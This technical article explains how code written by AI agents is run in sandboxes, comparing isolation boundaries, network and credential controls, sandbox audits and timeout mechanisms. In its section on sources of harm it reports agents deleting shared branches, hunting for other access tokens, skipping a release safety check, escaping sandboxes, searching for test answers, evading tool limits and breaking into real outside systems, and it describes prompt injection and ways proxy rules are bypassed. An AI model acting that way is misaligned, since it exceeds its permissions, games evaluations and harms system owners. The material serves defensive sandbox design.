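# Running AI-Generated Code in Sandboxes: Synchronous and Asynchronous Execution, and Resource Limits

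## What it means to run AI-generated code in a sandbox

A sandbox is an execution environment that restricts what a program can read, change, contact and consume. Web browsers use sandboxes to run the scripts on a page, and cloud companies use them to isolate customers' software from one another. Now that language models write programs, people also use sandboxes to run code that no one has read beforehand.

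The operator of a sandbox treats the code inside it as untrusted, without judging its author. AI Engineer's *Sandboxes & isolation*, a reference chapter for developers, recommends the same caution for generated code, downloaded packages and ordinary buggy software. The trusted system that runs the sandbox is called the host, and the untrusted code inside is called the guest.

The alternative to a sandbox is to have a person approve each action. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, first built its programming agent Claude Code that way. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of the permission prompts, and that people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to them. A sandbox applies the same rules to every command, which a tired person probably does not. Anthropic later added a sandbox in which commands could write inside the project folder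 without asking and had no network access by default. According to *How we contain Claude across products*, this reduced permission prompts by 84%.

### One turn of the agent loop

Most code of this kind runs on behalf of an agent, which is a language model that repeatedly chooses actions, has software carry them out, and reads the results. The model only produces text. When people say it "ran a command", they mean it produced a tool call, which is a structured request with a tool's name and some arguments, and the software around the model, called the harness, acted on that request.

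*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows one request through Codex CLI, an OpenAI agent that works on the user's computer. The user asks for an architecture diagram in the project's README. The harness assembles a prompt from the available tools, a description of the sandbox, the current folder and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model's reply contains a call to a tool named "shell" that specifies a folder and a command to run there, `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The harness runs the command under the sandbox's restrictions and collects the output. It then appends the tool call and the output, linked by a shared identifier, to the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again.

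The model now has the text of the file and can request an edit or a test run. The cycle repeats until the model sends a message without a tool call, such as confirmation that it has added the diagram. Bolin calls everything from the user's message to that closing message a turn, which can contain hundreds of tool calls.

The software that runs the model's commands enforces the sandbox's restrictions, even if the model doesn't follow the description of the sandbox in its prompt. The description specifies which folders the model may write to and when it should ask for permission, so that the model wastes fewer attempts.

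The sandbox also does not cover everything the agent does. In Codex CLI, it applies only to the built-in shell tool. Users can add other tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models, but those tools run outside the sandbox and have to enforce their own restrictions.

A designer also has to choose where the harness runs. In its developer documentation, OpenAI recommends keeping it outside the sandbox, on trusted machines, together with login details, billing, audit logs and the records needed for recovery. The sandbox then holds only the files and commands the model works with. Developers sometimes put the harness inside the sandbox too, which is convenient for a prototype, but then the code the model writes runs inside the same boundary as the software that is supposed to supervise it.

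Three terms from operating systems explain what a sandbox has to control. A process is a running program with its own private memory. The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls the hardware and shares it among processes. A system call is a process's request to the kernel for something the process cannot do alone, such as opening a file, starting another program or sending data over a network.

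The command in Bolin's example makes system calls to open the README, read it and print the text. Without system calls, it could do little more than arithmetic in its own memory. Private memory is weak protection by itself because it doesn't restrict system calls. On Linux, a new process normally inherits its parent's user identity and open files, and usually its environment variables too (named settings that often hold passwords and access tokens). A harness that doesn't prevent this passes its own credentials to every command it starts. Sandboxes differ mainly in what they place between the guest's system calls and the host's kernel.

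### Four sources of harm

Ordinary bugs in AI-generated code can cause harm without bad intent or an unusual model. A script might loop forever, fill the disk, or delete the wrong folder because a variable was empty. Agents can also cause harm by misunderstanding their environment. Anthropic's post on auto mode describes agents that mistake a shared resource for a test copy, or somebody else's branch of a project for their own.

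Over-eager actions occur when a model understands the request but goes further than the user would have approved. In one case from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another agent ran into a login error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens. A third saw a safety check fail before a software release and tried again with the option that skips the check. All of this code could pass a review for correctness, since it does what it was written to do.

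The harness feeds the output of every command back into the prompt, so any file or web page that a command prints can carry text from an attacker, and the model may follow that text as if the user had written it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The attacker doesn't have to break into anything and can simply put the text in a public project's README. Models have become good at resisting such text, but an agent that reads thousands of files from strangers gives attackers many attempts. On one benchmark built to test this resistance, Anthropic puts the success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 at about 0.1% for a single attempt and 5 to 6% when the attacker can adapt over 100 attempts.

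The remaining source of harm is a model that pursues its goal in ways nobody intended. Anthropic's post on auto mode describes a misaligned model as one with a goal of its own, which the company says it does not currently see in practice. Anthropic has, however, documented Claude models escaping a sandbox to complete a task and searching a project's history for the answers to a coding test. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) adds cases where Claude used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its web-fetching tool, or worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee.

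The most serious cases came from security exercises. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems. The prompts had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The investigators found that the models pursued the assigned task recklessly and tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real. They found no goals beyond the task. They believe the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

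A buggy script stops when it hits a restriction, but a capable model may spend hours looking for a way past it, so a sandbox has to withstand persistent attempts to get around it as well as bugs. Better models make fewer plain mistakes, but Anthropic's engineers observe that they are also better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to block.

It is often hard to tell which source caused an action. The agent that searched for access tokens could equally be described as over-eager or as pursuing its goal by unintended means. The label matters little for containment, because a guest cannot send out a credential that never enters the sandbox, whatever its reason for trying.

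### Reach, use and the tie to the caller

Suppose a model writes a short program that summarizes a table of sales figures. Anyone who runs it has to make three decisions, which people often treat as one: what the program can access, how many resources it can use, and how the run is connected to whatever started it, such as whether the caller waits for it to finish.

A sandbox's boundary limits what the program can reach. The program needs one input file and a place to write one result. Without a boundary, it could also read the user's other files, use inherited credentials and contact any server on the internet. A language runtime, a container or a virtual machine can provide the boundary, and these differ in strength.

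Resource limits control how much of the machine a program can use. Even a program that can reach nothing of value can do damage if it never stops, takes all the memory, or starts new processes until the machine can hold no more. Memory, processor time, storage and elapsed time each need a separate cap. These caps are a poor substitute for a boundary around what the program can reach, because without one, even a program limited to ten seconds has time to send a password file to a stranger.

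The harness usually has limits too, but they serve a different purpose. *Externalization in LLM Agents*, a review of agent design by Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), lists maximum step counts, cost ceilings, timeouts and limits on how many levels deep agents may start further agents. It treats sandboxing as a separate dimension of the design. A step limit keeps the loop from requesting more commands, but it doesn't stop a command that is already running.

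In synchronous execution, the caller starts the code and waits for it to end or time out before continuing. In asynchronous execution, the caller starts the code and immediately gets a handle, an identifier it can use to check on the run, read its output, cancel it or collect the result. Waiting is simpler when the code processes a small sales table, but a handle is more practical when the table takes an hour to process.

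Running a program asynchronously does not in itself isolate it. With the same file permissions and network rules, the summary program can read the same files and contact the same servers whichever way the caller starts it. A background process on a developer's laptop is asynchronous but may have access to everything on the laptop, while a program in a virtual machine can be very well isolated even if the caller blocks until it finishes. Asynchronous execution is easy to confuse with isolation because systems that run code as separate jobs often place those jobs on separate machines, which provide the isolation.

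With asynchronous execution, code may keep running while nobody is waiting for it, so someone has to be responsible for stopping it. Synchronous execution can have the same problem after a timeout, because the caller has stopped waiting but the program, or other processes it started, may still be running.

### Other meanings of "asynchronous"

Programmers call code asynchronous when one thread does other work while it waits for a slow operation. A harness written this way can still make the agent wait for each command to finish, so the keyword "async" in its source code doesn't show whether the agent runs commands asynchronously.

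In agent products, "asynchronous" can also describe the link between the user interface and the engine. *How the Codex CLI Agentic Loop Works in Detail* (2026) explains that Codex's user interface places messages, approvals and interruptions in a queue, and the engine sends back a stream of events. This keeps the interface responsive during a long command, but it doesn't determine whether the model has to wait for the command's output before its next step.

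"Asynchronous" has yet another meaning in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts many tasks and an algorithm adjusts it according to its scores. Training is asynchronous when the algorithm updates the model while attempts begun with an earlier version are still running. Each of those attempts may run code in a sandbox through ordinary blocking calls. For sandboxes, the relevant meaning is the narrow one, in which the caller gets a handle immediately and the code runs as a separate job.

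### From test programs to working sessions

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes an early sandbox for model-written code. The paper introduced OpenAI's Codex, then the name of a model trained on public code. The researchers judged programs by whether they worked, which meant running them. They wrote 164 small problems with an average of 7.7 tests each and drew 200 attempts per problem from the model. That made 32,800 programs for one measurement, too many to read before running. Most were probably wrong, since the model solved only 28.8% of the problems with a single attempt. The researchers also noted that public code like that used to train the model includes malicious programs.

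Their sandbox was meant to keep a program from altering the host or network, remaining there after the run, reaching sensitive resources or sending data out. They chose gVisor as the boundary. It handles a container's system calls itself, so the program has much less direct contact with the host's kernel. Firewall rules blocked all inbound and outbound connections except those needed to control the experiment.

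gVisor is still in use. Anthropic runs the code that Claude writes in the claude.ai chat service in gVisor containers, with files that last only for the session. The work inside sandboxes has changed far more than that part of the machinery. A test program from 2021 was a single function that either passed its tests or failed them, and nothing had to survive afterwards. OpenAI's current documentation describes sessions in which an agent installs packages, edits a folder of documents and starts a web server so that a person can look at the result. The work can pause for review and resume later in the same workspace. In the incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, single runs lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours of active work.

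Each part of the 2021 arrangement works less well for such sessions. Installing packages normally requires some network access, so a firewall that blocks nearly everything interferes with the task. Files persist between commands, so a mistake or a planted instruction in one command can cause damage many commands later. A caller can wait a few seconds for a test to finish, but over ten hours connections drop, servers restart and users close their laptops. The run therefore needs an identity and a lifetime that do not depend on the program that started it.

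## Where the isolation boundary is drawn

The program that summarizes a table of sales figures has to open `sales.csv`. Other software decides whether to grant that request and, if so, fetches the data. Isolation boundaries differ mainly in which software handles such requests. An attacker who wants to reach the host has to find a bug in that software, so the strength of the boundary depends largely on the software's size and quality.

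*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) divides the path of such a request into four layers: the guest program, the kernel it uses, a runtime that mediates between the sandbox and the machine, and the host's kernel. In a container, the guest uses the host's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and gVisor supplies an imitation of one.

### Who handles the request

The lightest boundary is a set of rules applied to an ordinary process. The process's request to open a file goes straight to the host's kernel, which checks the rules before opening it. *Airlock* (2026) describes a system that restricts its agent with Landlock, a Linux kernel feature that limits which files the agent may open, and a seccomp filter, which intercepts the agent's network system calls. *Flowsh* (2026), a shell for AI agents, uses bubblewrap to give each command a private view of the file system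 that contains only the permitted folders. If `sales.csv` is outside those folders, the kernel returns an error saying that the file does not exist. In both systems the guest shares a kernel with other programs, so a bug in any system call that the rules allow could give the guest control of that kernel.

An embedded interpreter removes the request. *Running Untrusted Agent Code Without a Sandbox* (Lovell, 2026), which uses "sandbox" to mean a complete remote computer, describes one from LangChain, a company that makes tools for agents. It runs QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine, inside WebAssembly, a binary format whose programs get a separate block of memory and cannot address anything outside it. JavaScript has no command for opening a file, and this interpreter doesn't add one. The program can read `sales.csv` only if the developer supplies a host function, a function in the surrounding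 software that the program may call. For the isolation to hold, the WebAssembly runtime and every host function have to be free of exploitable bugs. QuickJS is on the untrusted side of the boundary, so a bug there exposes only the interpreter's own memory.

Cloudflare, a web infrastructure company, runs agents' code in isolates, which are separate instances of V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser. An isolate can share a thread with the program that created it. File access goes through host functions here too. The guest reads files by calling methods on a virtual file system, which Cloudflare stores in a database and in object storage. But V8 is far larger than QuickJS, and here the engine forms the boundary. Varda, Pai and Gupta, in *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster*, acknowledge that security bugs are more common in V8 than in typical hypervisors, the software that runs virtual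 machines. Cloudflare therefore puts a second sandbox around the engine and installs V8 patches within hours.

A container is a group of processes with its own view of files, network and users. According to Docker's blog, a standard container makes its system calls directly to the host's kernel. To open `sales.csv`, the kernel looks it up in the container's private file tree. Containers use the same kernel features as Bubblewrap and differ from a restricted process mostly by including a complete set of system files. Their isolation depends on the security of every part of the kernel they can reach. In Daytona, a sandbox product that uses containers, Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the kernel version reported inside the container was exactly the host's. Any published flaw that an ordinary program can trigger in that kernel also applies inside the container. Docker normally blocks 44 of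 more than 300 system calls, but Daytona starts its containers in a privileged mode that switches this filter off.

gVisor, which Chen and colleagues chose for OpenAI's early Codex tests, puts a program called the Sentry between the guest and the host's kernel. The Sentry intercepts the request and handles it with its own implementation of Linux's file, network and memory functions. When it needs data from the disk, it makes a narrow, filtered call to the host. An attacker usually has to find a bug in the Sentry and then another in the host system calls that the Sentry may use. Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted 84 of those.

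A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. That kernel opens `sales.csv` in its own file system and, if the data is not yet in memory, reads blocks from a virtual disk. A monitor program on the host, such as Amazon's Firecracker, provides the disk by fetching the blocks from a file or a storage service. The host therefore handles requests for numbered blocks, not requests to open `sales.csv`. A bug in the microVM's kernel lets the program take over the microVM, which the operator already regards as untrusted. To escape to the host, the program has to compromise the monitor or the virtualization code in the host's kernel. Firecracker's standard filter limits the monitor to 55 different host system calls.

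In a full virtual machine, the request takes the same path, but the monitor imitates much more hardware. QEMU, a widely used monitor, can imitate graphics adapters and many other devices, so it can boot Android or a commercial desktop operating system. Each imitated device adds code that processes input from the guest and could contain a bug.

### Start-up, compatibility and memory

Published start-up times are rough and depend on what each measurement includes. In the table below, the figures for restricted processes, containers and microVMs come from *Agent Sandboxing*, an online guide that groups gVisor with containers. The WebAssembly figure comes from tianpan.co (2026) and the isolate figure from Cloudflare. A full virtual machine boots a complete operating system, which usually takes seconds or longer.

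| Boundary | Typical start-up | Software it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | under 10 ms | Programs for another operating system, or that need something the rules refuse |
| Interpreter in WebAssembly | under 1 ms | Shell commands and most existing programs; Python needs a special build that loads slowly |
| V8 isolate | a few ms | Most software outside JavaScript; Python and WebAssembly work but load more slowly |
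| Container | under 100 ms | Programs that need their own kernel or their own Docker service |
| gVisor | under 100 ms | Programs that use Linux features the Sentry lacks, such as parts of its packet filtering |
| MicroVM | 100–500 ms | Android, commercial desktop systems and heavy graphics |
| Full virtual machine | seconds or longer | Very little |

The limit on containers affects coding agents in particular, because an agent that builds and tests container images needs its own Docker service. Docker concedes that containers cannot safely isolate such an agent, and moved its agent sandboxes to microVMs for that reason.

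In production, the isolation boundary may account for only a small part of a sandbox's start-up time. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a service at Amazon that supplies containers in which models practise coding tasks during training. Creating a single sandbox took a median of 2.2 seconds, including scheduling, network set-up and a readiness check. For another set of tasks, the median was 4.1 seconds when the machine already had the task's files and 17.4 seconds when it had to download them. CubeSandbox, an open-source system, restored a small microVM from a snapshot in 0.08 seconds, so a heavier boundary doesn't have to mean a slower start.

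Memory use is harder to reduce. Varda and colleagues estimate that an isolate uses a few megabytes and a container uses hundreds, but these are a vendor's round numbers, and a container's memory use depends mostly on the software inside it. A virtual machine adds a second kernel with its own caches, and the extra memory is noticeable when one host runs hundreds of virtual machines.

### DeepSeek's four backends

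*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek uses to train and evaluate its models. One unit of DSec has about 160 machines and serves about 3 million sandboxes a day. The caller has to choose one of four backends for each task.

Short, stateless jobs, such as programming-contest answers, compilation and GPU benchmarks, go to a backend called FnCall, which runs them in existing containers and then tries to remove whatever each job left behind. This avoids starting a new container for each job, but the separation between successive jobs depends on the cleanup. Ordinary containers handle software-engineering tasks, in which an agent works on a whole code repository. Firecracker microVMs handle security exercises and tasks in which the model operates a computer. Full virtual machines run Android and graphics-heavy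 programs.

Huang and colleagues report stable operation with 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on one machine. They call these demonstrated operating points, not hard limits. On one machine that they sampled for a day, the peaks were 1,048 containers and 524 microVMs, a ratio of two to one rather than four to one. The unit has about 250 terabytes of memory, or roughly 1.6 terabytes per machine. That averages about 2 gigabytes per microVM with 800 running, or half a gigabyte per container with 3,200 running. These averages don't show how much memory the boundary itself uses, because the two backends run different tasks.

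Part of the difference comes from virtualization. When a microVM reads a file from its virtual disk, the host may keep one copy of the data in memory and the guest another. If 500 guests read the same system files, each can hold its own copy. A guest also doesn't automatically return memory it has finished using, so the host cannot give that memory to another guest.

DeepSeek's engineers reduced memory waste in two ways. Letting guests share the host's copy of read-only files cut peak memory use by 40.2% in a test, although peak processor use rose from 26.5% to 41.4%. Returning idle memory to the host cut memory consumption over the whole run by 21.2%. Without these measures, an operator would pay considerably more for the same isolation boundary.

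DSec also runs its containers, including those for FnCall, inside QEMU virtual machines. Code that escapes its container reaches the virtual machine's kernel, but the virtual machine still separates it from the hardware. Containers in the same virtual machine share a kernel, so code that crashes the kernel stops all of them. Agents on DSec have crashed kernels by accident.

### Amazon's choice of ordinary containers

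Sandman has no such second layer. It runs the model's code as root, the administrator account, in ordinary containers that share a kernel with other workloads on the machine. According to Yan and colleagues, the containers do not run in privileged mode, and those with network rules cannot send hand-made network packets. But the containers have no system-call filter, their system files are writable, and the container's root account is not mapped to an ordinary user on the host. The engineers do not claim that this setup protects against a malicious co-tenant.

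Sandman's developers give practical reasons for staying with containers. On Amazon's cloud, running each sandbox in its own microVM would require either whole physical machines or nested virtualization, in which one virtual machine runs inside another. gVisor only partly supports the packet filter that Sandman uses to block outgoing traffic, so switching to it could have weakened that block. They had not measured gVisor's overhead.

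This trade-off is defensible for a company that trains its own models on ordinary coding tasks, but it relies on the models not looking for kernel flaws. The missing system-call filter is harder to justify than the missing virtual machine, because a filter needs no special hardware.

An earlier version of Sandman blocked outgoing traffic from some sandboxes but did not check who was sending commands in. In a live check, an unrelated container on the same cluster ran commands inside sandboxes whose outgoing traffic was blocked. Such a container could have changed the files that determine a model's score. Sandman now requires a separate secret token for each sandbox and accepts connections only from the training job and the local machine.

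### Files, credentials and network traffic

Every isolation boundary determines which code handles a request, not whether the request should succeed. If a microVM contains the user's home folder and an access token and has an open network connection, the guest can send out the folder and token without exploiting a hypervisor bug. Lovell separates "execution isolation", which protects the host, from "capability isolation", which limits the data and actions that the guest can use.

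A sandbox can restrict access to some resources while leaving others open. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for software agents, kept its answer files out of the agents' containers but left the network open because the agents had to contact their models. The prompt included an instruction not to make network calls, but nothing enforced it.

Google Cloud's *Code execution in Cloud Run* describes sandboxes that, by default, block outgoing traffic, do not inherit environment variables, and cannot reach the metadata server, an internal address where programs on a cloud machine can obtain that machine's credentials. By default, sandboxed code can read the files of the container that started it but cannot change them. If a developer keeps a key in one of those files, the code can read it, and could send it out if outgoing traffic were turned on.

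The basic rule for files is to provide only what the task needs and to make it read-only where possible. *Steerability via constraints* (2026) describes a system in which the agent gets a read-only view of the project and works on a copy. The agent has no writable path back to the project, so a bad edit stays in the copy. DSec also has to protect some files inside the sandbox, such as its own logs. It uses AppArmor, a Linux access-control mechanism whose restrictions hold even when the guest runs as root.

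Credentials are safest outside the sandbox. Cloudflare lets a developer pass every web request from an isolate through a function that adds the credentials. The code in the isolate never receives them but can still use the access they provide, so the function has to check each request before authorizing it.

Rules for egress, the traffic that leaves a sandbox, differ in how much of a request they inspect. DSec filters by network address, port and protocol, which is enough to allow the Python package index and block the JavaScript one. The sandboxes in *Avalon-M1* (2026) also check the host, path and method of each web request, and they refuse any request that no rule allows. These finer checks matter because a permitted server can contain material that the operator wanted to withhold. In one set of coding tasks, the public server for Go packages also provided later versions of the project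 the agent was assigned. The rules can change during a sandbox's lifetime, so access can be wide during set-up and restricted before the agent's first command.

An operator can inspect encrypted requests only if the guest's software accepts the operator's certificates. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes sandboxes with these certificates already installed. It also describes a separate component for network policy, which works the same way for gVisor and microVMs.

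### Why a proxy setting does not enforce anything

Many sandboxes send permitted traffic through a proxy, a server that forwards some requests and refuses others. Operators often point programs to it with an environment variable such as `HTTPS_PROXY`. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes proxy configuration as "connectivity, not containment." Package managers and web libraries follow the convention of reading the variable, but the guest can clear it or run code that never reads it. If the machine has a direct route to the internet, that code can bypass the proxy.

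An enforced rule blocks direct connections. *Flowsh* sets the same variable, but its sandbox's only network connection is a socket to the proxy, so code that ignores the variable cannot connect to anything outside. *Steerability via constraints* uses firewall rules that reject traffic from the agent's account unless it goes to the proxy. Sandman installs its network rules before the agent's container starts, and the guest cannot change them even as root. These rules and the check on incoming connections together raise the median creation time from 2.2 to 3.7 seconds.

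Strict rules also reduce how much work an agent finishes. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran twelve coding agents on 89 tasks, first without restrictions and then with access to only a short list of servers, mostly read-only files, and no root access. Under the restrictions, every agent's success rate fell, by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by between 16% and 167%. Seven of the tasks could not be solved within the restrictions.

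Most of the drop in solved tasks probably came from losing root access, not from the network rules. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 71.9% of tasks without restrictions, 56.6% without root access and 53.9% under the full policy. Losing root also accounted for most of Grok 4.5's drop. This may help explain why operators such as Amazon leave the guest as root, although Yan and colleagues do not give it as a reason.

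### Testing a sandbox from the inside

Finding out what a guest can actually do requires running code in the sandbox, because a configuration only records what the operator intended. *SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) provides 51 short Python tests for this purpose. Nineteen look for information about the system, its folders and file ownership. Seventeen test whether code can read or change files or their permissions, and eight try to communicate with external systems. The remaining seven test dangerous operations, such as filling the disk or shutting down the machine.

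The researchers ran the tests on Dyff, an open-source platform for assessing AI systems. Dyff runs untrusted code in gVisor as an ordinary user, with resource limits and a rule that blocks outside traffic. Because the configuration might have been faulty, the researchers did not carry out the riskier actions in full. They checked whether the guest had permission to change files instead of changing them, and they replaced dangerous operations with harmless ones.

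The network rule blocked all eight attempts to communicate, while all eight succeeded when the researchers ran the tests directly on a research laptop. The guest could write to only two top-level directories. The researchers also found environment variables that contained keys, which led to a review of the configuration. The platform itself had made those variables available to the guest, so this was not a gVisor failure.

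"Denied" is a weaker result than it sounds, because the researchers also used this label for tests that did not return the expected output. Even when a harmless substitute was blocked, that does not prove that the real operation would fail. The researchers tested one deployment, in one programming language.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov later ran 28 probes in five products on the same machine, with default settings, to see which host details the guest could read. The guest could read none in two microVM products, one in a third, two in gVisor, and ten in the container product, including the serial numbers of the host's disks. The microVM leak came from a setting that an operator can change, gVisor's from two files that it does not imitate, and most of the container's from sharing the host's kernel.

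Products with the same type of boundary also varied. One microVM product had no system-call filter on its monitor, and another gave ordinary guest programs access to a virtualization device that most never need. The study left out attacks through the processor's hardware and attempts to exploit unpublished bugs, so a clean result means only that these probes found nothing.

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) lists *SandboxEval* beside a benchmark that measures whether models can break out of deliberately weakened containers. *SideKernel* (2026) compares sandboxes for coding agents by whether they have built-in features for common needs, because people are less likely to use awkward sandboxes.

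A single audit can miss that a rule present in one sandbox is absent from the next. Yan and colleagues checked six Sandman containers labeled as having no outgoing traffic, and all six reached the internet, because only a modified version of the software installed the rule that enforces the label. Sandman now accepts the label only if it also installs the rule. In *Arctic-SWE*, every sandbox tries to contact the cloud's metadata addresses when it starts, and the run fails if any respond. Davidovich and colleagues test every restriction before each run and do not start the agent if one is missing.

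## How a synchronous sandbox works and where it fails

Programmers also call synchronous execution a blocking call, because it blocks the caller until the run is over.

### A blocking call, step by step

Suppose a harness runs the sales-summary program in one of Cloudflare's remote sandboxes by calling a function named `exec` with the command `python summarize.py`. According to Cloudflare's *Commands*, the harness can also specify a folder, environment variables, a time limit and text for standard input, the channel through which a program reads what a person would otherwise type. If the program asks questions as it runs, the harness has to include the answers in this text beforehand, because nobody can type them later.

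The sandbox starts the program as a process. The program prints its summary to standard output and any error messages to standard error, a separate text stream. When it ends, it leaves an exit status, which is 0 for success and any other number for failure. `exec` returns both texts and the exit status in one object. The next line of the harness runs only after `exec` returns.

Cloudflare's *Execute commands* separates two kinds of failure. If the program starts and then fails, perhaps because the table lacks a column, `exec` returns normally with a non-zero exit status. If the command cannot start at all, `exec` raises an error in the harness. This distinction helps an agent because the model can write code to handle a missing column but usually can't fix a missing sandbox.

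The same steps apply when the interpreter is part of the harness's own program. jsrun's *AI Agent Sandbox* describes a Python library that runs JavaScript for agents. In its example, a user asks for the sum of the squares from 1 to 100. The model writes three lines of JavaScript that apply the formula n(n+1)(2n+1)/6, and the tool runs them with a limit of five seconds and 10 megabytes of memory. The model receives the result, 338350, as text before its next step. If the code fails or times out, it receives the error or timeout as text instead.

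### An endless loop in the host's own thread

Calls to an embedded interpreter and a remote sandbox can look identical in the harness's source code, but the harness waits for them differently. A remote sandbox runs the guest program on another machine, so the harness can handle timers and other users until the reply arrives. An embedded interpreter may run the guest program on the harness's own thread, the sequence of instructions that a processor works through one at a time. In that case, none of the harness's code on that thread can run until the guest program finishes.

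Node.js, a system for running JavaScript on servers, runs a program's JavaScript on one main thread, using an event loop. The loop runs each ready function to the end before starting the next. A timer that expires does not interrupt the running function. The timer's function waits until the loop next reaches its timers phase.

A developer might try to protect a host from a runaway guest like this:

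```js
setTimeout(stopGuest, 5000);
await evalCode("while (true) {}");
```

The first line schedules `stopGuest` to run after five seconds, and the second runs a guest that never ends. When the five seconds are up, the Node.js event loop is still inside `evalCode` and can't call `stopGuest` until the guest finishes, so `stopGuest` never runs.

The @sebastianwessel/quickjs library runs QuickJS inside WebAssembly, and its guide, *Basic Understanding*, includes a working example of this mistake. The host sets a timer to print "y" every two seconds, prints "start", and runs a guest with an endless loop, so "y" never appears. According to the guide, `await`, which lets a function pause while a slow operation continues elsewhere, makes no difference. The guest runs on the same thread as the host, and `evalCode` has to return before there is anything to wait for.

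On a Node.js server, a guest function that never ends blocks every client, because all requests and responses pass through the event loop. Servers that give each client a separate thread are less affected, because the operating system interrupts a busy thread to let the others run. *A Sense of Time for JavaScript and Node.js* (Davis, Williamson and Lee, 2018) describes deliberate blocking as an attack called event handler poisoning and notes that people had already reported hundreds of vulnerabilities to it. An ordinary bug in generated code can block the server in the same way.

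Reviewing code before running it is an unreliable defense, so a time limit has to work even when nobody foresaw the problem. jsrun's guide suggests asking a language model to look for infinite loops first, but a program can get stuck without a visible loop. One example from Node.js is `(\/.+)+$`, a search pattern meant to recognize file paths. On a text of 100 slashes followed by a line break, the search takes practically forever because each additional character can double the work.

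### Interrupting the guest from inside the interpreter

One remedy is to make the interpreter check the time. Before the guest starts, the host supplies an interrupt handler, a small function that checks whether the time limit has passed. The interpreter calls it periodically while running guest code and stops if it returns true. This works on a single thread because the interpreter calls the handler directly, without going through the event loop.

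The library quickjs-emscripten includes a ready-made handler that interrupts guest code after a given time, which is one second in the library's introductory example. The guest can't cancel the interruption, because the interpreter raises an error that guest code cannot catch. In a test from rquickjs-sys, a package for using QuickJS from the programming language Rust, the handler ends an endless loop even though the guest has wrapped it in code that catches errors.

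The host is still blocked until the deadline. With a one-second limit, one bad program can make every other user of that thread wait a second, and ten in a row can make them wait ten seconds. Developers also have to turn the limit on. In @sebastianwessel/quickjs, there is no limit if the timeout is 0 or undefined.

WebAssembly runtimes can build similar checks into compiled code. Wasmtime's *Interrupting Wasm Execution* describes two methods. With "fuel", the host gives the guest a fixed amount, which the guest uses up as it executes instructions. The same program with the same fuel normally stops at the same place every time, which helps in reproducing failures. With "epochs", another thread increases a shared counter, for example once a second, and the guest stops when the counter reaches a set limit. Epochs slow the guest by about 10%, less than fuel does, but the stopping point varies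 from run to run. With either method, the host can end the guest or pause it and perhaps resume it later.

Neither method is on by default. Without one, a guest that keeps the processor busy will block its thread, as a participant noted on the forum of the Bytecode Alliance (2025), the organization behind Wasmtime. Fuel and epoch checks also work only while WebAssembly code is running, so they can't interrupt a host function that waits forever for a network reply. In an earlier discussion, a developer at the Bytecode Alliance (2024) confirmed that this is intentional and recommended writing slow host functions asynchronously so that the host can abandon them.

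A library from the software company HubSpot that embeds Python in Java programs has the opposite gap. A timeout takes effect only when the guest script calls a host function, so a script that only does arithmetic keeps running past its limit. The library runs scripts on a fixed number of threads, and HubSpot warns that enough runaway scripts can occupy all of them. Its documentation suggests running untrusted code of this kind in a separate process. Anyone choosing an embedded interpreter should test its timeout with both a pure computation and a host function that never returns.

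### Ending the guest from another thread

The other remedy is to move the guest to a worker, a separate thread with its own event loop. The main thread stays free, so its timers run on schedule and it can end the worker when time is up. The command for this, described in Deno's *Worker.prototype.terminate*, stops all JavaScript in the worker as soon as possible. The host then starts a new worker with no data left over from the old one.

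Some interpreters, such as Pyodide, a version of Python for WebAssembly, need a worker even for an ordinary interruption. According to Pyodide's *Interrupting execution*, Python's usual interrupt system relies on forcing a running program to give up the processor, which WebAssembly cannot do. Pyodide therefore has to run in a worker and share a small block of memory with another thread, which writes to that memory to request an interruption.

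Sending data to a worker requires extra processing because the main thread cannot hand over its JavaScript objects directly. It has to convert the data into a form it can send, and the worker has to rebuild it. This takes almost no time for a small sales table, but converting a very large one could block the event loop. In a measurement from Node.js, converting an object into 50 megabytes of text took 0.7 seconds and converting it back took 1.3 seconds.

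A supervisor and an interrupt handler work well together. OpenClaw's *Code Mode internals* describes an experimental feature of the OpenClaw agent that runs model-written JavaScript in worker threads. When the guest runs in QuickJS, an interrupt handler inside the worker enforces the time limit, and the parent thread keeps a separate deadline in case the handler fails. By default, OpenClaw uses Node's built-in `vm` module, which runs code in a separate set of global variables. In this mode, it may reuse a worker after a successful run but discards it after a failure, timeout or cancellation. OpenClaw's developers caution that neither a worker thread nor `vm` is a security boundary, so these measures keep the host responsive but do not stop a hostile guest from reaching the host's files.

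### Promises that outlast a timeout

The timeout option in Node's `vm` module stops a plain endless loop, but it can fail when the guest code schedules work for later. JavaScript programs do this with promises, objects that represent a result not yet available. A function attached to a promise runs after the current code has finished.

Node.js' *VM (executing JavaScript)* gives an example with a timeout of five milliseconds. The guest attaches a function with an endless loop to an already resolved promise. Its main code finishes in time, so the call returns successfully and the host prints "done executing". Node.js then runs the function on the host's thread without a timeout, so the loop never ends.

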